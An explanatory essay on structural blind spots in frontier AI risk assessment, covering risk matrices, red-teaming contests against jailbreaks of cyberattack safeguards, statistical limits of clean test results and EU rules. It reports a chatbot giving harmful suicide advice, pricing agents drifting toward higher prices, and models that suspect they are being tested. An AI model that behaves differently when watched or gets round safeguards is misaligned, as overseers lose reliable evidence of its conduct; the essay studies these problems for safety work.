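# Structural blind spots of the risk assessment methods used for frontier AI

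## How frontier AI risk is assessed and what a structural blind spot is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that build such models. Unlike a narrow AI system, which does one job such as reading X-rays, a general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft letters, and people can use it for tasks its developer never planned for. This breadth makes the risks hard to list, because the same model can help a nurse, a student and a ransomware gang.

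Developers and regulators assess frontier AI risk mostly with methods borrowed from aviation, nuclear power, finance and computer security, which all had long experience in judging risk before anyone trained a large language model. Each method needs its inputs in a certain form, and some harms from AI do not fit that form.

### The steps and the methods

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the three steps of risk assessment between a planning stage, which sets the scope and the criteria for acceptable risk, and a mitigation stage, which reduces the risk. One of its examples is a criminal group that uses AI to collect email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, and then attacks small firms with ransomware.

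Risk assessment starts with identification, in which assessors have to notice the hazard (such as a model that writes working malware), the event it could lead to and the people it would hurt. In analysis, they estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. In evaluation, they compare that estimate with the risk criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

In older industries, the criterion can be a number. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is only a proxy for risk, since it often leaves out who would use the ability and in what circumstances.

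The five methods enter at different steps.

| Method | What its users do | Usual step | What they must be able to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Build a small set of plausible futures and examine each for risks | Identification | A few distinct futures |
| Threat modelling | Set out who or what could cause harm, to whom, and by which steps | Identification | A source, a victim and a path between them |
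| Red-teaming | Deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully | Analysis | A bad behaviour that shows up during the test |
| Delphi elicitation | Collect anonymous expert judgments over several rounds, with feedback between rounds | Analysis | A question that experts have grounds to answer |
| Risk matrix | Rate a risk by its likelihood category and its severity category | Evaluation | A separate risk with one likelihood and one severity |

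This placement is approximate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, puts the first two methods under identification and the other three under a combined heading of analysis and evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues discuss threat modelling under analysis and warn that the term has two meanings. In cybersecurity it covers threats to a system, but in frontier AI it sometimes covers threats that the system poses to others.

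### When a blind spot is structural

A structural blind spot is a class of harm that a method cannot represent, even when people apply it well, because of the form of its inputs or outputs. This differs from poor execution, which more time, staff or skill can fix. For example, a red team with one week might miss a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that it would have found in a second week. Bengio and colleagues are describing poor execution when they warn that finding no risks does not show the risks to be low, since teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs.

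Suppose millions of people consult a well-behaved model before every decision and slowly lose the habit of deciding for themselves. A tester looking for bad answers would find nothing to report, even after a year, because each answer is fine.

This suggests testing whether a perfect user of the method could write the harm down in the form the method requires. If they could, but the harm was missed, somebody did the work badly or without enough resources. If they could not, extra effort will not help.

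The test needs two stipulations. First, the perfect user has unlimited time, money and skill but only the knowledge available at the time. Otherwise the test would be useless for Delphi, because an all-knowing expert panel would have no blind spots. Second, what the user writes down must keep whatever makes the harm a harm. For example, a user can enter "gradual loss of public trust" in a cell of a risk matrix, but the cell still holds one likelihood and one severity, which poorly describe something that is already under way and gets a little worse each month.

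A red team could follow volunteers for six months, and an analyst could add a time axis to a risk matrix. These changes might remove a blind spot, but only by changing the method's form, so the original method's blind spot is still structural. Distinguishing structural blind spots from other gaps helps a developer decide whether to put more money into a method or change it.

### Emergent, cumulative and low-signal harm

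Three classes of harm strain the methods most, and they overlap.

Emergent harm arises from interactions between components, systems or people, rather than from any one of them alone. For example, suppose two retailers each let an AI agent set prices. Each agent follows its instructions but also reacts to the other, and prices settle higher than either retailer intended. An inspector who examined the agents separately would find nothing wrong.

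Cumulative harm builds up from many acts or effects, each too small to count as an incident. For example, a pupil loses almost nothing by having a chatbot write one essay, but may not learn to write if it writes every essay for three years. Such harm doesn't fit naturally into incident databases. It also falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, which is limited to single incidents.

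Low-signal harm leaves little trace in the evidence collected because it is rare, subtle or delayed. Ziosi and colleagues note that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. If a model occasionally gives dangerous advice in such a language, few testers will see it and few complaints will reach the developer. Finding rare harm of this kind is partly a matter of effort, since enough tests in the right language would reveal it. Delayed harm is harder to find because it has not yet happened when the test takes place.

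In AI, "emergent" can also describe abilities or properties that appear unexpectedly in a single model, often as developers make it larger. A model can have such abilities without causing emergent harm, and the pricing agents above don't need them to cause it.

### How the methods came to AI

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the older techniques to AI as a set. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.) Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010, an international standard that catalogues risk assessment techniques, and added popular ones from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100.

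They then excluded techniques that apply only to a firm's own business risks, neglect rare catastrophes or aim to keep staff reliable at routine tasks, along with many designed for hardware failure. Among the rest, they favoured those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine different people's views and give some clarity about the future. This left ten techniques: three for identification, five for analysis and two for evaluation. They strongly recommended risk taxonomies (structured lists of types of risk), the Delphi technique and risk matrices, and recommended scenario analysis less strongly. They left red-teaming out of scope because it is an established information security technique, and threat modelling is not among the ten.

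The grades are slightly at odds with the criteria, because the three strongly recommended techniques mostly assess risks one at a time, while the techniques that deal directly with interactions ranked lower. One of these is system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for accidents that can happen even when every part works. Koessler and Schuett illustrate it with an aircraft's brakes. During anti-skid braking, the wheel-speed signals may briefly read zero, and two separate controllers can then both have incorrect information about the wheels' motion. Koessler and Schuett only "encourage" this technique, largely because it takes so long to learn and apply. That reason is sensible, but companies following the advice in order would reach the tool best suited to emergent harm last.

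Koessler and Schuett called the techniques on their list "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI. They advised companies to test models for dangerous abilities as well, and not to rely on any single technique.

Bengio and colleagues now list all five methods, though the evidence that companies use them is uneven. Many companies run red teams. Meta and Anthropic have both described their use of threat modelling, and some developers include basic risk matrices in their published safety frameworks. For Delphi, Bengio and colleagues cite only research on possible futures with advanced AI. They also find that evidence on how well any of these practices work in the real world is still limited.

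### What the EU expects

The EU's AI Act has since made much of this a legal duty for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code online.

A company that signs the Code first lists the risks that could stem from its model and adds a set that the Code specifies for all signatories. It develops scenarios for each risk. It also gathers outside information and tests the model; the Code's suggestions include expert panels, incident databases and surveys for the information, and red-teaming for the tests. It then uses the scenarios to model how the risk could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a score, a probability distribution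 or a risk matrix; one of the Code's examples is "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high". Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally by using tiers defined by model capabilities, with a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do.

The text therefore names scenarios, red-teaming and matrices. Threat modelling falls under the broader heading of risk modelling, and Delphi is at most one way to run an expert panel.

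Each step depends on the one before it. If the identification method leaves a harm off the first list, the later steps produce no scenario, model or estimate for it. Missed harms can still be added later, because companies must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour or "emergent properties" (the second sense of the word), and must keep monitoring a model after release. But companies must still turn whatever they find this way into a named risk with a probability and a severity.

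Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and a provider may show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The obligations behind the Code are binding. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models must comply by 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

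The risks being assessed include diffuse harms as well as sudden disasters. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) names cybersecurity, loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The last two can do a little harm to each of very many people, and Ziosi and colleagues single out discrimination and human-rights harms as hard to estimate clearly.

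### Where things stand in 2026

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature stage by stage, from planning to mitigation, and identified 39 open problems, which they sorted by type. About a dozen are shortcomings in implementation, where people agree on what to do but do it unevenly or not at all, which is close to poor execution. Nearly half are mismatches between frontier AI and established risk management, and most of the rest reflect a lack of scientific consensus. The proportions are only weak evidence, because the labels are a matter of judgment and the list isn't meant to be complete. Still, if the main cause were a lack of effort, one would expect implementation shortcomings to be the largest group.

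Several of the problems closely fit the three classes of harm. Many companies now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is the company's previous model or a competitor's current one, it moves with every release. Each comparison can then look harmless while total risk climbs, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Even a perfectly executed comparison would miss this, because it measures only the difference between two models.

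Current methods are also limited in assessing emergent harm, because most tests cover a single model in isolation and tests with several interacting agents remain underdeveloped. Companies tend to accept or reject risks one by one, and often don't say how they combine these decisions into a judgment on the whole model. Quantitative risk models might eventually connect some of these separate assessments, but they are at an early stage.

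The starkest case in the review is that of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The teenager's conversations with ChatGPT showed that the model had given harmful advice and instructions and had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, over months and across many separate chats. A good tester could have caught some of those replies individually, so this is partly a failure of execution. But the pattern that built up across the chats is visible only to someone who reads them together. Developers evaluate many of their controls on model behaviour in short interactions, while Ziosi and colleagues think the most severe risks develop gradually. They conclude that existing standards and AI safety practices are not enough on their own, and they deliberately propose no replacement.

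## Risk matrices and the risks they rank wrongly

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour indicates how urgently to act. They usually use the matrix to rank the findings of the other methods, so a company could identify a risk correctly, test for it well, and still neglect it because it was in the wrong cell.

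### How a matrix works

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (JPT, 2014) describes a typical procedure in the oil and gas industry. A team chooses the size of the grid, most often five by five, and lists what could go wrong. It then assigns each outcome a probability band and a cost band and plots it on the grid. Green means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means the company must act.

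The bands can be words or numbers. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, requires each axis to cover every outcome that assessors consider possible, typically in three to eight bands. This is manageable for a vehicle or a ship. But some researchers take seriously the possibility that frontier AI could cause human extinction, so the same few bands must cover everything from a minor nuisance to extinction.

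The usual standard for judging whether a matrix ranks risks correctly is expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. For example, a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. Most of the criticism below is about whether a matrix ranks risks in the same order as their expected losses.

### Matrices in frontier AI

Ziosi and colleagues list risk matrices among the common techniques for combining ratings expressed in words. The EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows matrix entries in words, such as "unlikely" by "high", or in percentages and euros. Several of the flaws below depend on whether a matrix uses words or numbers.

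The chipmaker NVIDIA has a framework that is close to a matrix but has no grid. As Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe it, assessors give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms is 0.5, 1 or 2. Severity means duration plus speed of onset, so the formula has no term for how many people are harmed. "Gradual / cumulative" onset gets the lowest value, 0.5. A frequent, permanent harm that is hard to detect and has the middle value for predictability scores 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32 if it strikes instantly. If it builds up gradually, it scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20, although the final damage may be the same.

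This makes some sense because a slow harm leaves more time to step in, but people have to notice it first, and they often miss slow harms. NVIDIA also has safeguards besides the score. The company says it is not currently developing frontier models, and any such model would automatically go into the highest of five risk categories, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. Simkin and colleagues add that the exact score of a single risk means little and that the scores are useful for comparing risks, but scoring systems of this kind are weakest at comparison.

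Two careful teams could also put the same risk in different cells if they read the wording of a framework differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve AI companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions.

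### Cox's argument

In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a matrix can do worse than guesswork. His example is a two-by-two grid in which frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both is low, a risk above 0.5 on both is high, and the other two cells are medium.

Now suppose that worse events are rarer, along the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. Five risks on this line come out as follows.

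| Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

Every risk on the line that is rated low is larger than every risk rated medium. A risk on the line is rated low when its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. The product of frequency and severity peaks in the middle of that range, at about 0.14, and falls to 0.125 at either end. Outside the range, the rating changes to medium and the product keeps falling towards zero. A manager trying to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore do better to toss a coin, which would be right half the time, than to follow the matrix, which would always be wrong.

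The straight line is an extreme case, and a matrix does better when risks are scattered evenly across the grid. But it is normal for severe events to be rare and mild ones common. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern in many if not most places where people use matrices, because decades of risk management have made the worst hazards rare. AI probably fits the pattern too, since chatbots often make small mistakes and catastrophes, if they happen, will be few.

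*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains that the underlying problem is geometric. Points with the same expected loss form a downward-sloping curve. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow that curve, and some cell will always contain both larger and smaller risks than its neighbour.

Cox identified three requirements that one can still set for a risk matrix. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small change should not take a risk from green straight to red, and risks of equal size should share a colour, at least in the red and green zones. A two-by-two grid cannot meet all three, and a three-by-three grid can do so with only one colouring, in which the cell for the highest likelihood and severity is red, every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band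 is green, and the rest are yellow. Even then, a yellow risk can be smaller than a green one.

That colouring makes the worst possible outcome green whenever its likelihood falls in the lowest band. If that band is "below 1%", a one-in-200 chance of extinction gets the same colour as a trivial nuisance. If the designer colours the cell red instead, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction also becomes red, and the matrix breaks Cox's rules.

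### The open-ended top category

Cox also found that matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which he called range compression. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

The compression is worst where a category has no upper limit. In the drilling matrix that JPT describes, any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A loss of just over $20 million therefore falls in the same column as one about 2,500 times larger, such as the roughly $50 billion that the 2010 Macondo blowout cost BP. AI researchers face the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the top band of one severity scale runs from $100 billion to beyond $10 trillion.

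A risk matrix can misrank two AI risks even when assessors have judged both correctly. In an invented example, one risk is a 10% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people (100 expected deaths), and the other is a 0.1% chance of human extinction (about 8 million expected deaths). If "catastrophic" begins at 1,000 deaths, both go in the top severity band, and the difference in severity between them is lost. The accident is more likely, so it ranks at least as high as extinction, and usually higher, although its expected death toll is 80,000 times smaller.

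The likelihood axis can also be open-ended. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the ten-pound leak is rated higher because each spill is larger, even though the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week. The risk from a popular AI model could be underrated in the same way, because the model can repeat a minor error millions of times a day and no band lies above "frequent".

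### Wide and disputed probabilities

Each risk gets one cell, so the assessors have to choose one likelihood band. Suppose half of a company's experts put the chance of a model escaping its developer's control at one in ten, and the other half put it at one in 10,000. The average is about 5%, which might count as "unlikely", but none of the experts believes that figure. The matrix doesn't record their disagreement, which is probably the most useful thing the company has learned, since it suggests that more research would be worth funding.

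Krisper points out that placing an estimate in a matrix cell replaces the estimate's own range of uncertainty with the width of the cell's band. The matrix then no longer shows whether the original estimate was more or less precise than the band.

Severity has the same problem. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack, if it happened, would have a 90% chance of doing $1 million of damage and a 10% chance of doing $10 billion. The most likely damage is $1 million, the average is about $1 billion and the worst case is $10 billion. An assessor could defend using any of these figures, and they belong in very different columns of the matrix. Cox concluded that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. An organisation can still make its ratings more consistent by picking a convention. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, rates a "reasonable worst-case"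 version of each risk, but this leaves out the rest of the distribution of outcomes.

This blind spot is structural because even a perfect user of a matrix, who knows exactly how wide the uncertainty is, has to put the risk in a single cell. A company under the EU Code can avoid the problem by submitting a probability distribution instead of a matrix.

### Evidence from oil wells

These arguments show what can go wrong in theory. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined matrices that engineers use. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers, found 527 that mentioned risk matrices and discarded those from before 2000. They kept the papers that both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. After they removed repeated examples, 30 were left.

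The matrices in all 30 papers broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight, the layout allowed a risk in a yellow cell to have a larger expected loss than the risks in red cells. The team also found a problem Cox had not discussed: the direction of the scoring scale can reverse the ranking, although it should make no difference. In 25 of the papers a higher score meant a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score did.

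The team's example is a well that is losing drilling fluid. This could lead to severe fluid losses, trouble controlling the well, or a blowout, which is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas. Engineers score the probability and cost of each outcome from 1 to 6 and multiply the two scores. Subtracting each score from 7 reverses the scale, so that 1 becomes the worst.

| Outcome | Probability and cost | Score when 6 is worst | Score when 1 is worst |
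|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40%, $1–5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well control trouble | 10%, $5–20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5%, over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

The blowout moves from last place to first, though nothing about the well has changed. The matrix also can't be used to determine which order is right. Severe fluid losses have an expected cost of $0.4–2 million. The expected cost of the blowout is just over $1 million if a blowout costs a little more than $20 million, but $2.5 billion if it costs as much as Macondo.

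The study is limited because its thirty papers all promote matrices and come from one industry's database, so they are not a random sample of users. It shows that the matrices were badly built, but not that they led to bad decisions. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, though they concede in a footnote that using one may be better than doing nothing.

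### Evidence from infected blood

Vatanpour and colleagues wanted to know whether Cox's reversal happens with real data. They chose infections spread by blood transfusion because Canadian records from 1987 to 1996 showed how common each one was, mostly among donors. They judged the severity of twelve infections using criteria from Britain's National Health Service and gave each a value from 10 to 100,000. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), as in the cases Cox had warned about.

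The matrix showed clear range compression, since its "low" category held risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. But it did not reverse the order of any of the real risks, because every infection rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated low.

Vatanpour and colleagues had to invent data to find a reversal. They fitted a curve to the twelve infections and generated four extra points from it to fill a gap in the middle of the frequency range. The matrix rated two of these points medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50. It rated TT virus, a very common infection with very mild effects, low, although its risk on the same curve was 10. A reversal is therefore possible with realistic numbers, but no two real infections in the study produced one.

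Even that is partly due to the colouring. If the bands are numbered upwards from the lowest, TT virus is in band 6 for frequency and band 1 for severity, a total of 7, while the two medium points each total 6. A matrix coloured by these totals would not have placed TT virus below the medium points.

### What better design can fix

Much of this can be fixed. The most useful change is to make the scales logarithmic, so that each band covers values ten times larger than the band below. Assessors can then number the bands on each axis, add the two numbers and colour the matrix by the total. Two risks whose totals differ by two or more are always ranked correctly. If the totals differ by one, the lower-ranked risk may still be the larger one, but by no more than a factor of ten. If the values only double from one band to the next, that factor falls to two. Narrower bands can make Cox's reversal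 as small as assessors want, but they can't eliminate it.

Adding the scores also fixes the problem with reversed scales. In the drilling example, the totals are 9, 8 and 8. On the reversed scale, where the lowest total is the highest risk, they are 5, 6 and 6, so severe fluid losses rank first both times. This flaw comes from multiplying scores that were meant only to show an order, although Thomas and colleagues call the flaws of matrices inherent in their structure.

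The open-ended top category is also simple to fix, by adding severity bands until the scale reaches the worst case. Ten tenfold bands are enough to go from a single death to the death of all humanity. The lowest likelihood band is harder to fix, because it runs down to zero and nobody knows where in that range an unprecedented AI catastrophe belongs.

People misread logarithmic scales. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia et al., 2021) describes two randomised online experiments in which a total of 2,699 people answered questions about invented flood risks. Matrices did not always work better than a short paragraph of text. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports that users of a standard matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. It helped to label the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, so that the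 labels showed how fast the values grew.

The colours in a risk matrix can also bias decisions. The Winton Centre found that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people had this preference most strongly. An AI company might likewise choose a safeguard that moves a risk from red to yellow over one that removes more risk but leaves the colour unchanged.

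### The case for keeping matrices

Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the oil and gas findings at a 2013 conference, practitioners in the audience replied that matrices were still good communication tools. He answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation". Krisper also wants to replace them with methods that use real quantities and probability distributions throughout.

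Vatanpour and colleagues are less critical of risk matrices. They think building one can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, and they advise using the result to "inform, but not drive" decisions. They also point to drinking-water plans in Alberta, Canada, where planners assign numbers to frequency and consequence in advance and use the product to place each risk. This probably avoids rankings that are worse than random, provided the numbers are sound.

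Krisper's fully quantitative approach is hard to apply to the worst risks from frontier AI, because the data mostly don't exist. But this is a better reason to use wide probability ranges than matrix cells, because a range from one in 10,000 to one in ten shows how little the experts know, while "unlikely" does not. The advice of Vatanpour and colleagues seems right for a first meeting, where the aim is to sort dozens of risks and find out where people disagree. It gives much less support to using a matrix to decide whether to release a model.

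### Low risks that add up

Even with nearly any improvement to the grid, users cannot treat a particular number of low risks, or a single low risk that occurs many times, as equivalent to a medium one. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which recommends matrices, includes this problem in a list of their limitations that Vatanpour and colleagues quote.

Suppose a company lists 100 independent ways its model could cause a serious accident, each with a 1% chance of happening this year. Each might reasonably be rated green. The chance that at least one happens is about 63%, but the matrix shows only green ratings, and no rule exists for combining them into a yellow or red one.

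The result also depends on how finely the assessors divide the list of risks. "Criminals use the model for ransomware" might be rated medium. If the assessors split it into attacks on hospitals, schools, banks and so on, each entry may be rated low, even though the model is no safer. Assessors could do this without intending to understate the risk, since a longer and more detailed list looks like more careful work.

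A company that signs the EU Code must judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable and whether the overall systemic risk is. It can't judge the overall risk by combining ratings such as "unlikely" for likelihood and "high" for severity.

Matrices that give probabilities in percentages and losses in euros work better, because expected losses can be added even when the risks are connected. But the total covers only harms that somebody entered as separate risks. If two risks make each other worse, neither cell includes the extra damage. The matrix also leaves out harms that build up from acts too small to list, such as pupils slowly losing the habit of writing for themselves.

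## Red-teaming and harms that tests rarely show

For frontier AI, much of the evidence for the likelihoods and severities in a risk matrix comes from red-teaming. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" played the Soviet Union in planning exercises. In AI, red-teaming is much better suited to finding harms that appear as a bad reply or action while someone is watching than harms that are rare or delayed.

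### From brief to report

A red-teaming exercise starts with a brief that sets which version of the model the testers will attack, what harm they are looking for and what counts as success. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage, including how much time the testers have and whether their resources match those of a real attacker. It also describes three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds of online workers or event visitors, and language models that attack other models automatically. After the team attacks the model, graders decide which attempts succeeded. The developer then fixes what it can, tests again and publishes a summary, often in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and the tests it went through.

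Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how this works in practice. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which is very good at hacking, only to vetted partners. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards. Its classifiers look for requests about cyberattacks and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The red teams had to find out how much effort, skill and persistence it would take to get help with an attack despite these safeguards.

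Anthropic wrote a set of realistic tasks, such as developing ransomware or exploiting a software flaw. It chose tasks that two earlier models could usually complete, so that any failure would be due to a refusal or a block rather than a lack of skill. A tester could find a way to complete one task, or a "universal" jailbreak that worked on most or all of them. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because an attacker needs to find only one.

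| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two successes, both on simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 | No successes |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours; later some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
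| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another technique | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No successes |

The automated attacker was a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It got Opus 4.7 with its normal safeguards to complete 73% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, so the fall to 5% is a real improvement. Automation makes it easy to repeat the same test on each new model, but the human testers were better at finding new ways around the safeguards.

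Anthropic also published caveats. Contest participants could not automate their attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block, and the public contest's safeguards were similar but not identical to Fable 5's.

Grading was fairly easy here, because a piece of ransomware either works or doesn't. It is harder when harm is a matter of judgment. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the model's replies to people in distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Feffer and colleagues point out that developers train automated graders on existing collections of offensive replies, which cover only certain types. These graders may therefore mark a new type of harmful reply as harmless.

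After the fixes, developers test again. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated attacks. New attacks are needed to find new weaknesses, because retrying old jailbreaks only shows whether past fixes have held.

### What success and failure show

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but an attack can fail either because the model is strong or because the attacker is weak. Red-teaming therefore gives a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, which may be greater than the testers found.

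The Fable 5 results show how a single test can make safeguards look stronger than they are. The private contest drew 2,000 submissions and none succeeded, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers got answers to questions about cyberattacks within hours. The results are compatible because the contest required a whole task, while the institute's early success was on single questions.

Anthropic expects the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, but does not claim they are perfect. Red-teaming can support a claim about how much effort an attack takes much better than a claim that no weakness exists. Anthropic later added that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that a casual criminal won't find one in an afternoon, but weaker evidence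 about a well-funded group with six months to work on it.

Tests of a model's abilities also give lower bounds. Ziosi and colleagues note that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. The system card reproduces UK AI Security Institute results in which Mythos 5 didn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, although the slightly older Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten attempts. The institute drew no strong conclusion from this and said that letting the model work for longer would probably improve its results.

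### The rule of three

Statistics can put a number on how little a clean result rules out. Suppose that a team runs n independent trials and that the model has the same chance p of misbehaving in each. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. For a hundred or more trials, the rule is nearly exact.

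After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A model that fails once in every thousand uses would pass all 3,000 trials about one time in 20. Over a billion similar uses, it would fail about a million times.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
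| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails at such a low rate. Greater confidence requires more trials, since the bound at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n. A single observed failure raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

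A company can automate 100,000 trials for a harm that a machine can recognise. Three billion trials would be very expensive, especially if people had to check the results. But more trials could still close the gap, because each one slightly lowers the upper bound on how often the harm occurs, as long as the trials resemble real use.

### Why attempts are not a sample of use

The rule of three applies only when trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use, and red-teaming usually meets neither condition.

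The 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public contest took roughly 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds each, so many were probably small variations on an earlier attempt. Such repetition raises the upper bound that a clean result can support. The 2,000 clean submissions in the private contest would give an upper bound of 0.15% if they were independent. If they were 50 ideas tried 40 times each, the effective sample size would be closer to 50, and the bound would be about 6%.

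Testers also choose what to try, and they usually look for trouble, so they see a higher failure rate than ordinary users do. OpenAI, for example, selects test conversations that are likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that withstands thousands of determined attacks will probably also respond safely to most ordinary questions.

A team can also miss a whole area of use. Suppose that 1% of real conversations are long chats in a language that none of the testers speaks, and that the model gives harmful advice in 10% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses, as in the earlier example. The team could run three million trials in English without seeing a failure, and the rate would still be 0.1%. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) makes the general point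 that testing gives only limited insight into how a system's hidden risks are distributed.

Before release, a developer cannot solve this problem by randomly sampling real conversations with the new model, because there are none. The developer can replay prompts that people sent to the previous model, but this shows only the new model's next reply, not how a person would have answered it. Replaying prompts also would not show failures between several agents unless the developer ran those agents together.

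Anthropic and Bengio and colleagues both report that recent models also often suspect they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

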